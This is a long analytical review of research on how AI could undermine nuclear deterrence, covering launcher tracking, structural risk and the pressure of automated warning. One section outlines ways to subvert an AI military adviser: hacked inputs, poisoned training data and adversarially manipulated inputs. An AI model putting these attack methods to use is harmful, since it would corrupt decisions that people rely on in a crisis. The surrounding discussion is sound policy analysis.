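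The earlier example of A and B, which used Kent's index of first-strike stability, shows how much of the danger comes from belief. With a working tracker, A's threshold for striking fell to 0.18 and B's to 0.71, and the index dropped from 0.73 to 0.13. If the tracker is useless and A knows it, but B is convinced that it works, B's threshold still falls to 0.71 while A's stays at 0.85, so the index is 0.61.

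Therefore, if only one side wrongly believes the tracker works, the danger grows, but much less than it would with a working tracker. It grows because B thinks A's threshold is 0.18 and will take any hint of an attack more seriously. The danger is greatest if A also believes in the useless tracker. Both thresholds then fall as far as they would if it worked, and if A does attack, B will have missiles left to fire back.

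This possibility helps explain the paper's claim that a nearly effective tracker might be more dangerous than one that already works. Geist and Lohn worried about AI that works "just well enough to feed uncertainty". A system that doesn't work threatens nobody, and the owner of a perfect one might get its way in a crisis without fighting. The owner of a system between these extremes can easily make a terrible mistake. Suppose a rival has twenty launchers and the system has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. It will find all twenty only 12 per cent of the time and will miss two on average. If the owner thinks the chance of finding each launcher is 99 per cent, it will expect to find all twenty 82 per cent of the time.

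A nearly effective tracker is more dangerous than a perfect one if the measure is how likely a first strike is to end in retaliation. But a perfect tracker would make striking first more tempting, and its accuracy would not reassure the target country.

Workshop participants agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI enabled a new capability, before anyone understood its limits. Horowitz reached a similar conclusion in 2026 with a three-stage account of how people come to trust a technology. At first they expect too much of it. Then they trust it less than they should, often because of early accidents, and eventually their expectations match what it can do. Horowitz places the greatest risk to stability in the first stage, when a government might take risks in a crisis because it overestimates its surveillance. Horowitz presents this as theory and says AI is too new to nuclear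 forces for anyone to test the theory.

There is better evidence that perceived threats change what governments build. Russia's worries about its mobile launchers helped bring back large silo-based missiles, and Geist and Lohn saw the Status-6 nuclear drone, later named Poseidon, as another attempt to guarantee retaliation. Countries can also react to threats aimed at others. The United States wanted to track the launchers of minor nuclear powers, and Russia and China feared that the same technology would eventually threaten them. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* suggested that better American tracking might lead North Korea to decide it needed more launchers. These are all effects on arms race stability. The RAND paper has no example of a leader coming close to striking first because of a rival's AI.

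### Whether AI could find the launchers at all

Loss and Johnson (2019) gave the Complacents' position a fuller defence in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, arguing that a disarming strike requires near-perfect performance, which AI achieves only in predictable settings. Photographs of missile launchers are far rarer than photographs of lorries, so a system trained to make as few errors as possible will tend to classify launchers as lorries. Adding synthetic pictures of launchers reduces that error but leads the system to mistake more lorries for launchers. The rival can also repaint or redesign its vehicles, and nobody can test the system under real conditions because a disarming strike happens only once.

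Some of their objections, such as AI's inability to learn rich concepts from a few examples, described the technology of 2019 and may not last. The problems of deception and testing don't depend on how advanced the AI is. But Loss and Johnson conceded at the end that a government might consider an imperfect capability good enough to order a strike, especially if it also overestimated its missile defences. They also conceded that countries with small arsenals would not believe assurances that AI would not threaten their weapons. Such countries might give field commanders advance authority to launch, which would make an accidental or mistaken launch more likely.

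Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, replied that spies, satellites and human analysts would help AI by narrowing the search and checking the results. Kallenborn also argued that an attacker would need only one moment when it knew where everything was, and that in a crisis neither side could tell whether the other had reached that moment. If American bombers took off, Russian leaders might wonder whether the United States feared an attack or was preparing one. This argument about perception is convincing, but the one about human checking is weaker because checking takes time, as Kallenborn admits. By the table above, a check that adds seven minutes to a three-minute flight raises the minimum from one warhead to three.

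Geist later moved toward the Subversionists. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued that technologies for misleading an enemy were winning out over the long-promised ability to see the whole battlefield. In the full article, published in War on the Rocks, they imagined "fog of war machines", automated planners that would flood an enemy's sensors with fakes until neither people nor AI could make sense of the data.

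Geist developed the idea in a 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. In a review of the book titled *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin (2025) describes Geist's two reasons for thinking that more sensors and better AI won't expose nuclear forces. First, some of the data will be wrong or planted, and it's impossible to tell from the data which parts to ignore. Second, the computation needed to fit all of it into one consistent picture grows faster than computers can keep up with. Lin notes that this second result holds for the worst case. Real situations may be easier, and an approximate answer may be enough.

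The book's other argument seems stronger. A country whose launchers are becoming easier to find will take countermeasures. It knows its own forces better than its enemy does and can test decoys against a simulated attack, and Geist thinks AI would be most useful for this. RAND has since given similar advice. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette 2026), which Geist co-wrote, recommended that the US military look for ways to use AI for deception.

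Better hiding would weaken the case that AI will expose launchers, but it would not refute the argument about perception. In *Deterrence under uncertainty*, Geist still expects that AI could have a huge effect on stability even if retaliatory forces remain safe. Deception can also leave a government unable to trust its sensors. That government may be less willing to attack launchers it can't locate, but it will also find it harder to tell a false alarm from a real attack.

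### AI as a trusted adviser

Geist and Lohn thought the United States was unlikely to give AI direct control over its launchers. But AI could still influence a nuclear decision as a decision support system, software that advises human commanders. DeepMind's AlphaGo had just beaten the world's best player of the board game Go, and Geist and Lohn thought an AI system might be able to play parts of a military wargame better than any human by 2040. Once leaders had seen that, they would probably take its advice as seriously as a human adviser's. Participants who found this hard to imagine tended to be older than those who could imagine getting used to it.

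Success at wargames would be a poor reason for such trust. No nuclear exchange has ever taken place, so there are no real examples to train on, although human advisers have the same problem. And when a driver asks a computer for directions, nobody is trying to make it fail. In a nuclear crisis, an adversary has three ways to subvert the system:

- **Hacking.** An intruder can change the data going into the system, the answer coming out, or the answer on its way to the screen.
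- **Attacks on training data.** An insider or hacker can swap the examples from which the system learns, or an adversary can behave misleadingly for long enough to set a false precedent.
- **Manipulated inputs.** Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make a trained system misidentify it. In a crisis, an adversary might move its forces or time its public statements in a pattern chosen to mislead the system.

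Manipulated inputs are especially hard to guard against because the adversary doesn't need access to the system. Testers can try such manipulations beforehand, but only the ones they think of.

The danger in the launcher case comes largely from a rival overestimating the system, while the bigger problem with the adviser is that its owner may trust it too much. But the adversary can also be overconfident. It might think it has found a pattern of launches and trajectories that the AI will classify as harmless even as the missiles approach, and attack because it expects no retaliation. If it is wrong, both countries will be in a nuclear war that neither would have chosen.

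Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, judged that reliable AI advice in such conflicts was still far off. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the US military has already used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and put together strike packages in its conventional war on Iran, in which it hit more than 13,000 targets. Researchers have so far studied AI's part in nuclear decisions mainly through simulated crises. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping as reserving the authorisation and execution of a nuclear launch for human judgment, a condition that a leader would still meet when following a machine's advice to launch.

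### How AI might make war less likely

Geist and Lohn also thought AI could help. More reliable early warning would ease the dilemma of launch under attack, since a government could prepare to fire quickly with less fear of reacting to a false alarm. An AI adviser that made fewer mistakes than people would be stabilising in the long run. Better intelligence would make it harder to prepare an attack in secret. It might also reassure allies, so that the United States could protect them with fewer weapons, which would reassure its rivals.

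They set demanding conditions for this virtuous cycle. All sides would need equally good intelligence, because a country that fell behind would feel more vulnerable than before. Governments would have to be right to trust their systems, and their intentions would have to be benign. The last condition assumes away much of the problem, since rivals with benign intentions who could see each other clearly would have little to fear.

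The boldest proposal was "radical transparency", in which a state gives its rival a copy of the AI system that advises it on escalation. The rival could then see what would provoke a nuclear response, which would make miscalculation almost impossible. But the rival could also escalate to just below that threshold, or use its copy to look for ways to fool the system. Geist and Lohn answered that a state should assume its enemy will get the system anyway, and shouldn't use one that can't withstand this. That is sensible engineering, but they also expected subversion to remain effective for a long time, so by their own standard no such system would be ready to share soon.

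### Which dangers require a failure

Accounts of the paper for a general audience tended not to distinguish between the dangers it described. The World Economic Forum's article, which came from RAND, told the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly dismissed a computer's warning of an American attack in 1983. Petrov's computer had malfunctioned, but the paper's main argument about launchers doesn't depend on a malfunction.

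| Route to war | Does an AI system have to fail? |
|---|---|
| A tracker works, and the rival fears losing its launchers | No |
| The rival wrongly thinks that a tracker works | No |
| A state attacks because it overrates its tracker, which misses some launchers | Yes |
| Leaders follow bad advice from an AI system | Yes |
| An adversary feeds false data to an adviser or warning system | Yes, because of sabotage |
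| A state wrongly thinks it can fool its rival's warning system, and attacks | No |
| A state predicts its rival's reactions well, and takes more risks as a result | No |

Better testing and security would reduce the risks that involve a failure, but would do little to ease a rival's fear of losing its launchers. They might even increase that fear, because a tracking system that has passed rigorous tests is a more convincing threat.

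## How AI governance researchers made the nuclear case an example of structural risk, 2017 to 2019

In the late 2010s, most people who wrote about the risks of AI focused on systems failing or people misusing them. Neither category covers a tracking system that makes war more likely by working well. Allan Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot, political scientists linked to Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed another way of explaining such risks, and nuclear weapons became their clearest example. They were helping to found AI governance, the study of the politics and institutions around AI. The engineering belongs to the related field of AI safety.

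### Nuclear weapons in the field's first plans

Dafoe raised the subject before RAND published its paper, in *Governing the AI Revolution*, a 2017 talk at the machine learning conference NIPS. The talk listed six extreme challenges that near-term AI might pose, including strategic stability, mass unemployment and automated surveillance. The slide gave three dangers for strategic stability: autonomous escalation; counterforce attacks made easier by AI intelligence gathering, hacking and drones; and automated nuclear retaliation, especially in a world with hypersonic missiles.

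Dafoe went further in a podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Dafoe argued that even if algorithms and computer chips stopped improving, states could collect more data and build more sensors. Satellite images, undersea sensors and social network analysis might then be enough to reveal most missile submarines and mobile missiles. This was a bold suggestion, though Dafoe offered it only as a possibility. Geist and Lohn had concentrated on mobile launchers and were looking ahead to 2040, and Snyder and Pelopidas later gave good physical reasons to doubt that quiet American submarines were at risk.

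In the same interview Dafoe pointed out that a government's belief about what its rival believes can start an arms race. Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world had alarmed security experts, though he made it while chatting with Russian students about their science projects. A government that doesn't think AI is strategic still has to worry if it thinks its rival does, because the rival may take risks to get ahead. Schelling had described the same sort of fear about surprise attack sixty years earlier.

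Newcomers to the field met the nuclear argument early in their reading. In July 2018 Zwetsloot (2018) released *Syllabus: Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, a reading list that grew out of a two-week course at Yale that May. "The New Era of Counterforce" is one of its nine introductory readings. The RAND paper appears under arms control, which Zwetsloot noted hardly anyone had yet connected with AI. Some researchers were asking whether states could limit AI weapons, and others how AI would affect arms control in other areas, which Zwetsloot described as "primarily nuclear, at least thus far". Zwetsloot also recommended Schelling for the theory of bargaining and arms control, but warned that most of the theoretical readings never mention AI.

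Dafoe (2018) set out the whole field in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, with help from many people, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The agenda names four sources of catastrophic risk:

- AI-enabled surveillance and weapons make totalitarian rule very hard to overthrow.
- A great-power war, possibly nuclear, starts as a preventive attack, starts inadvertently or escalates faster than people can manage.
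- Someone builds AI that is better than humans at most things and doesn't share human values.
- Competition forces everyone to give up what they value, a little at a time, in order to keep up.

Dafoe's account of the war mixes a large first-strike advantage with a shift in power, but these causes work differently. Ellsberg and Kent modelled the danger from a first-strike advantage. A shift in power may lead a state to attack today because it expects to be much weaker in ten years, even if both sides have secure forces. In Ellsberg's formula, this expectation is part of L0, the loss that comes with peace. AI could increase that loss without exposing any launchers if the state expected it to give its rival a big economic or military lead.

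The agenda lists the security of nuclear retaliation among the things AI could change, citing Geist and Lohn and Lieber and Press, but its chapter on international security contains no direct questions about second-strike forces. The chapter's questions concern autonomous weapons and cyber operations, whether governments will take control of AI research or make it secret, and how to avoid or end a race to build advanced AI. Dafoe uses nuclear weapons as a historical comparison, asking what the nuclear arms race can teach about an AI race, and what might be the equivalent for AI of the letter in which Einstein and Leo Szilard alerted Franklin Roosevelt to the atomic bomb. Several possible institutions for AI also have nuclear models. One would verify compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, and another would control the dangerous technology itself, as American planners proposed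 for atomic energy in 1946.

Elsewhere the agenda includes the question of whether AI could make crises unstable, and it lists undersea sensor networks among other technologies worth studying. But it contains far more about using nuclear history to govern AI than about protecting nuclear forces from AI. Many people took up the historical questions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that treats the nuclear age as a precedent for AI strategy, including proposals that borrow ideas about stability between rivals.

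An early version of the idea of structural risk appears in the agenda's chapter on AI safety, under the name "AI systemic risks". Dafoe described it as the study of harm that emerges from a system of competing and cooperating agents, and called this perspective relatively neglected. His example was inadvertent nuclear war. AI might change the strategic situation too quickly for governments to develop the understanding, norms and institutions to cope, and so raise the risk of war without any accident or misuse. Dafoe cited the RAND paper here too.

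### The last step in a causal chain

Six months later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) gave the idea a new name, structural risk, and devoted an essay to it, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, on the national security website Lawfare. They began with the two familiar categories, accident and misuse. Accident risk comes from AI behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misunderstands what is in front of it. Misuse risk comes from people using AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm, for example by faking a video of a politician.

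Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought both categories were useful but complained that people who use them tend to look only at the last step before the harm, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. The remedies then address that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. The full chain of causes is often much longer, and a government could intervene at many earlier points.

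Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example was the outbreak of the First World War, which, on one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause. Interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, so leaders who mostly wanted to defend themselves had to make huge decisions while unsure what their neighbours were doing. The trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. The logic is nonetheless close to Ellsberg's, because a timetable that makes delay more dangerous lowers the level of suspicion at which a frightened government will act.

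Zwetsloot and Dafoe took their term from social science, where "structure" means the environment and incentives in which people act. As a test, they proposed asking whether changing one agent's behaviour would greatly reduce the chance of harm. Explanations based on misuse or accidents assume that it would, if a malicious person had different motives or access, or if an engineer were more careful. A structural explanation assumes that the risk would stay about the same. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than to ask who set it off.

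AI and structure influence each other. AI can change structure by putting pressure on even competent and well-meaning leaders to make risky choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that this worry had so far been "most clearly articulated in the area of nuclear strategic stability", and they summarised the argument, familiar from RAND and from Lieber and Press, that fear of losing once-secure forces pushes even defensive states to escalate early in a crisis. On this argument, AI can raise the risk of war even if no AI is used in the fighting.

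The nuclear example suited Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument because it needs no malfunction, malicious actor or superintelligence, and they could draw on sixty years of theory. But they added that "It remains to be seen how plausible this scenario really is". This caution was sensible, since neither Lieber and Press's work nor RAND's workshops had produced an estimate of how likely the scenario was. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also gave other examples, such as AI that helps hackers more than defenders, or that favours large companies until they become monopolies. In conference slides, Dafoe (2019) listed strategic stability as one of more than a dozen political challenges from near-term AI, and noted that competition between great powers makes many of them worse.

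Structural pressures can also cause risks from AI, including some that look like ordinary accidents. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they worried that an oversensitive car would look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

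Armies face a similar problem. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, knew that autonomous weapons could cause serious accidents, and thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from their speed. A national government can change a car company's incentives through regulation and liability, but no authority has that power over rival states. In nuclear affairs, the two directions of influence can reinforce each other. A state builds a tracker because of a rivalry, its neighbour feels threatened and responds, perhaps with a big silo-based missile, and the first state then has a reason to build a better tracker.

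Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers and ethicists then shaping AI policy, and they wanted more work on international norms and institutions. They admitted that such norms and institutions require a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, the technical means to monitor compliance and the political means to punish violations. They cited the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as encouraging precedents. The 1972 treaty restricted the kind of nationwide defence that Kent later found destabilising.

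They hoped that leaders would cooperate after realising that structural risks are shared. This is the weakest part of the essay, because a country can understand a structural risk and still prefer its advantage. In the earlier example, the tracker makes war more likely for both countries, but it also means that A would suffer far less in a war. A may decide that being able to disarm B is worth the extra danger. Lieber and Press had already recommended roughly that, at least against weaker opponents.

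### A tracker, a false alarm and a hacked adviser

The one-agent test sounds simple, but nuclear cases show that the answer depends on which decision one imagines changing, and when.

Suppose A can now track B's launchers and a crisis has begun. If A elects a leader who would never strike first, B is safer but cannot know it, so it is still afraid. If B's leader becomes more patient, A would still lose much less by striking first than by being struck. One leader's restraint changes little, so the danger is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.

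A few years earlier, the answer might have been different. A could have decided not to build the tracker, or B could have bought better decoys, much as the Soviet navy eventually built quieter submarines. Either government, acting alone, might have prevented most of the danger. A defender of the essay can reply that competition makes such choices unlikely. Lieber and Press, for example, expected the United States to build better sensors for conventional war whatever it decided about nuclear strategy. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the test depend on a prediction about what governments will do under pressure, and people can disagree about that.

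When the Soviet warning system malfunctioned in 1983, Stanislav Petrov's good judgment may have prevented a disaster, but it did not reduce the risk of another false alarm, which might have come on another officer's shift. Engineers could have reduced that risk for everyone afterwards by fixing the system. By that standard, the false alarm looks like an accident with an engineering solution.

The danger of a false alarm also depends on how vulnerable each side's forces are. By Ellsberg's arithmetic, leaders would wait out a false warning when both sides' forces are secure, but the same warning can be enough to start a war when one side's launchers are exposed.

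The hacked adviser is the hardest case to classify. An intruder changes the data going into an AI system that advises a leader on escalation, and the leader follows the bad advice. If only one foreign intelligence service could do this, the obvious remedy would be to block or deter it, and calling the case misuse would be enough. If ten could do it, stopping one would leave nine, which is closer to the avalanche case. Yet the leader could end the danger alone by switching the adviser off, but might refuse for fear that rivals with AI advisers would decide faster, which is Work's reason for adopting autonomous weapons. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) similarly treats poor use of AI tools in uncertain decisions as a form of misuse that the surrounding rules and incentives make worse.

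Other researchers have replaced the one-agent test with tests that are easier to apply. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023) counts a harm as structural if the AI system works as intended and its operator doesn't seek to hurt anyone. This test correctly classifies the tracker's harm as structural if A built it for defence. But it makes the classification depend on A's motives, which B can't observe. If A built the tracker to coerce B, the harm becomes misuse, though B has the same reason to be afraid.

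### Whether structure is a separate kind of risk

These cases suggest an objection to listing structure as a third type of risk beside accidents and misuse. If bad incentives contributed to the Uber crash, and could contribute to a hacked adviser or a mistaken launch, then structure lies behind most accidents and most misuse.

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone largely accepted this in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022). They noticed that people were using "structural risk" to mean different things, and argued that structure is mainly a perspective for examining how incentives contribute to any risk. On this view, people should not ask what proportion of AI risk is structural.

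An example with invented numbers shows why they were right about the proportion. Suppose that a serious false alarm happens once every ten years, and that it leads to war one time in ten if nuclear forces are vulnerable and one time in a thousand if they are secure. With vulnerable forces, the risk of war from false alarms is about 1 per cent a year. Perfect warning systems would remove all of that risk, and secure forces would remove 99 per cent of it. The two shares add up to 199 per cent because the war depends on both causes. A government can usefully ask how much each remedy would achieve and what it would cost.

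Clarke and Whittlestone still thought two groups of risks were worth naming. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash. The second is risks that don't seem to be about AI but that AI helps to cause, such as the loss of second-strike forces. They wrote that this loss could happen without malice or incompetence, but their description fits that claim poorly, because it has states using AI to find and sabotage each other's launch facilities, and sabotage is a hostile act. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's version is better because the fear of losing the weapons is enough to create the risk.

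One commenter took the objection further and thought the post still relied too much on the split between accidents and misuse. The commenter objected to calling the Uber crash simply an accident, and found it hard to believe the engineers hadn't realised that switching off the brake would probably make the car less safe. Clarke replied that the post wasn't meant to call it only that, and that the scheme now seemed mostly an unnecessary and confusing abstraction. Clarke added that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, often mixed, and that people should keep all three in mind. Another comment favoured the distinctions lawyers make between intent, recklessness, negligence and true accident.

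David Krueger criticized the two older categories in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), where "x-risk" means a risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. One commenter took Krueger to mean that much of the danger, perhaps most of it, comes from negligence, which is neither an innocent accident nor deliberate misuse. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that the word "accident" doesn't excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, the word "structural" was the one that suggested nobody in particular was at fault. This is a real drawback of the term, because a government that spends years learning to find its rival's missiles has made a decision, and talk of structure can make it seem as if nobody did.

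Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, agrees that most AI risks have structural underpinnings but tries to keep structural risk as a class. Kilian sorts structural risks by whether the causal chain starts with existing social pressures, the AI system itself, or a feedback loop between the two. The loss of secure nuclear forces belongs with the risks that start with an AI system. Kilian adds that the mere suspicion that a rival could destroy an arsenal might be enough to upset deterrence, as Geist and Lohn had argued.

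This scheme doesn't answer the objection. Kilian concedes that it is hard to decide what came first, and gives the use of AI to design a biological weapon as an example of a risk that begins with the system, though most people would call that misuse. A class that includes the tracker, the bioweapon and the hasty release of an untested model is too broad to be of much use to a policymaker. Kilian also says that research on how structural risks develop is still limited, with strategic weapons and deterrence one of the few exceptions, so the nuclear example was still among the best developed five years after the Lawfare essay.

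The idea of structural risk withstands these criticisms if it is treated as a perspective. For most AI risks, it adds a cause to an explanation that already includes a bug or a culprit. When the tracker works correctly, there is neither, so an analyst who looks only for accidents and misuse can miss the risk completely.

### Later uses of the term

By 2025 researchers were using the word more loosely. Google DeepMind, where Dafoe later took charge of frontier safety and governance, made structural risk one of four risk areas in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). It defined structural risk as harm for which no single agent is at fault, but built its strategy around misuse and misalignment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a similar class "systemic" and warns that most real risks will combine several categories. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*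 (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has one heading for risks from the incentives of interacting agents and another for governance that fails to keep up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes even biological and chemical misuse as a structural concern.

The nuclear argument has changed less than the term "structural risk". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also argues that automated systems, incomplete information and pressure to respond could together produce military escalation without an AI deciding to start a conflict. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls nuclear instability an underrepresented catastrophic risk from AI, and warns that better intelligence could reveal the positions of missiles and submarines. It connects this risk with competition between AI developers, because a race to build AI that matches humans in all areas would leave governments less time to calm crises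 and negotiate agreements when they might need to do both.

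## Speed, automation and machine advice as pressures to escalate

Retaliation takes time as well as weapons. One of Wohlstetter's six hurdles for a retaliatory force was receiving the order to fire. A country with perfectly hidden missiles still fails at this step if an attack kills its leaders or cuts their communications before they decide. The research of 2017 to 2020 therefore described a second way AI could make nuclear war more likely, by speeding up the fighting until a government feared losing its chance to respond. That government might then hand decisions to machines or junior officers, or plan to fire sooner.

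Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) gave one of the fuller accounts of these pressures in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*. They wrote mostly about older automation that follows fixed rules, as an autopilot does. They thought machine learning was still too easy to fool for nuclear operations, and they expected cautious bureaucracies to be slow to adopt it there. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, later ran a Pentagon office for emerging military technology.

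### From a faster war to an earlier launch

The pressure to escalate begins with conventional weapons. An autonomous aircraft can react faster than a pilot, and many small advantages like this add up to a faster campaign. Robert Work called this fighting at "machine speed". Some Chinese scholars expect a "battlefield singularity", when events move faster than people can make decisions. A government on the slower side might fear losing the war, or contact with its nuclear forces, before it knew it was losing.

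Horowitz and colleagues thought such a government might automate more of its launch process, put its forces on higher alert, authorize field commanders in advance to fire, or adopt a doctrine of striking first. Each of these makes retaliation more certain but a mistake harder to stop. Nuclear forces must always fire when ordered and never fire otherwise, and the political scientist Scott Sagan considers it effectively impossible to guarantee both. Speed helps meet the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet.

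A country that can fire sooner, with fewer people involved, gives its rival a reason to speed up too. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation might help if only one side adopts it, because that side's leaders gain time, but might do harm if both sides use it to react at machine speed. Neither government can fix this by slowing down on its own, which makes it a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.

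Horowitz applied the speed argument to autonomous weapons in another 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, asked in the title of a 2020 article whether AI in nuclear warfare would be "a perfect storm of instability". In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) cite Johnson for the worry that computers may act too fast for anyone to notice and correct an error. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes, though the market recovered and a city hit by a nuclear weapon would not.

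Autonomous weapons could also start the escalation by accident. One might strike a regional command post that is also connected to the enemy's nuclear forces, or a cyber weapon might spread into a nuclear network. A third country could hack one side's weapons to widen a war between two of its enemies. Because these attacks would happen at machine speed, the victim would have little time to work out who was responsible or whether the attack was deliberate.

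Missiles can also shorten the time for a decision. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, and hypersonic glide weapons could cut this to less than ten. These weapons manoeuvre around sensors and defences with the help of AI, so the defender detects them later, although they are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles.

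Horowitz now sees good reasons to doubt parts of the chain. Nuclear war plans already allow for losing a conventional war, often quickly, and even a rapid defeat need not destroy a country's ability to retaliate. The danger is greater if conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because an attack on one may disable the other. AI could also recognise a missile launch sooner, giving leaders more time to think carefully. With less pressure on them, they would be less likely to rely on a snap judgment.

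In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND used a wargame to explore these pressures in a conventional conflict. Players could set how autonomously their forces operated, and they used these settings to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

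The RAND study was exploratory, and one wargame is little evidence of how often such escalation would occur. But the players turned to autonomy to send a signal. They were using the loss of human control as a threat, so better engineering alone would not have removed their reason for giving machines more freedom.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. A siren sounded, and a large red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike". The computer gave the warning its highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had "a funny feeling" in his gut and put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He correctly reported the warning to his superiors as a malfunction.

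The outcome of such an alarm depends on how far people trust the machine and on how much they could lose by waiting. A simple model, with invented numbers, separates the two. Suppose a leader who receives a warning can fire at once or wait for a check that will settle whether it is real. Let q be the leader's estimate of the probability that the attack is real, and s the share of the retaliatory force that the country would lose by waiting. W is the loss from starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. V is the loss, as the leader sees it, from having the whole retaliatory force destroyed before it can fire. Firing at once looks better when

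q × s × V > (1 − q) × W

If the leader dreads both outcomes equally, so that V = W, this simplifies to q > 1/(1 + s).

| Share of the force lost by waiting (s) | Leader fires if q is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.53 |

A leader who shared Petrov's estimate of 0.5 would wait in every case, though only narrowly in the last, while one who believed the screen and put the probability at 0.95 would always fire.

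Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment, makes leaders more confident that a warning of attack is real. It can lead to a launch even when a country's forces are secure. Competition between states affects how likely those forces are to survive a first strike. If a rival's weapons become faster or better at finding launchers, waiting becomes riskier, and a doubtful warning becomes enough to prompt a launch. Automation bias is mainly a source of accidental escalation, while competition is a structural pressure, and a real crisis could easily involve both.

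Automation bias, which is well documented outside nuclear affairs, makes a human in the loop a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In flight simulators, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid did worse at monitoring than people without one. They missed problems that the aid didn't flag, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews operating Patriot missile defences shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say, but they trusted their automated systems.

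Good design can reduce the bias. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that Petrov's screen could have shown the flash the satellite had measured and left him to interpret it. But interpretation takes time, and a government that fears losing its forces within minutes may prefer a screen that displays "missile strike".

Fear can also affect how a government sets up its warning system. American officials worry most about false alarms. Chinese officials, according to research that Horowitz and colleagues cite, worry more about missing a real attack, because they doubt they would detect a sudden disarming strike. A system designed to miss nothing will usually raise more false alarms, so competition can make accidents more likely as well as more dangerous.

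The Soviet Union also had a kind of machine adviser. The KGB, its intelligence service, developed a computer program called VRYAN to track the balance of power with the United States. Soviet leaders were meant to use it to judge when they would need to strike first to stop the United States gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted the leaders' existing beliefs, and VRYAN's assessments then reinforced those beliefs. Many of the leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more willing to trust numbers. In late 1983, Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it feared that Able Archer, a NATO exercise, was cover for an attack.

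This resembles the trusted adviser in RAND's 2018 paper, except that VRYAN's error came without hacking, from people who fed it the data their superiors wanted to see. It's hard to know how much the program mattered, since Soviet leaders were already afraid. But VRYAN is better evidence than any modern simulation that a nuclear-armed government might build such a system and let it shape the government's view of an enemy.

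### Perimetr and the case for a dead hand

The Soviet system Perimetr, also known as Dead Hand, is an example of competitive pressure leading to automation. Accounts differ, but Soviet leaders would reportedly have switched it on during a crisis. It would then use light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it would check for communications with the General Staff. If no order to stop arrived within a set period, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker, who could then launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

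Former Soviet officials disagree about whether the military ever put such a system into operation. In most accounts, the final step still required a person, a junior officer in a bunker who would have had every reason to think that Moscow had been destroyed.

The Soviet Union kept Perimetr secret from the United States, which seems odd for a deterrent. According to former Soviet officers, the system was meant to influence Soviet leaders. If they knew the country could retaliate even after their deaths, they would feel less pressure to fire on an ambiguous warning. In the model above, Perimetr reduced what they would lose by waiting. It also moved the risk later. During a crisis, a nuclear accident combined with a broken communications link might have looked like a successful American attack.

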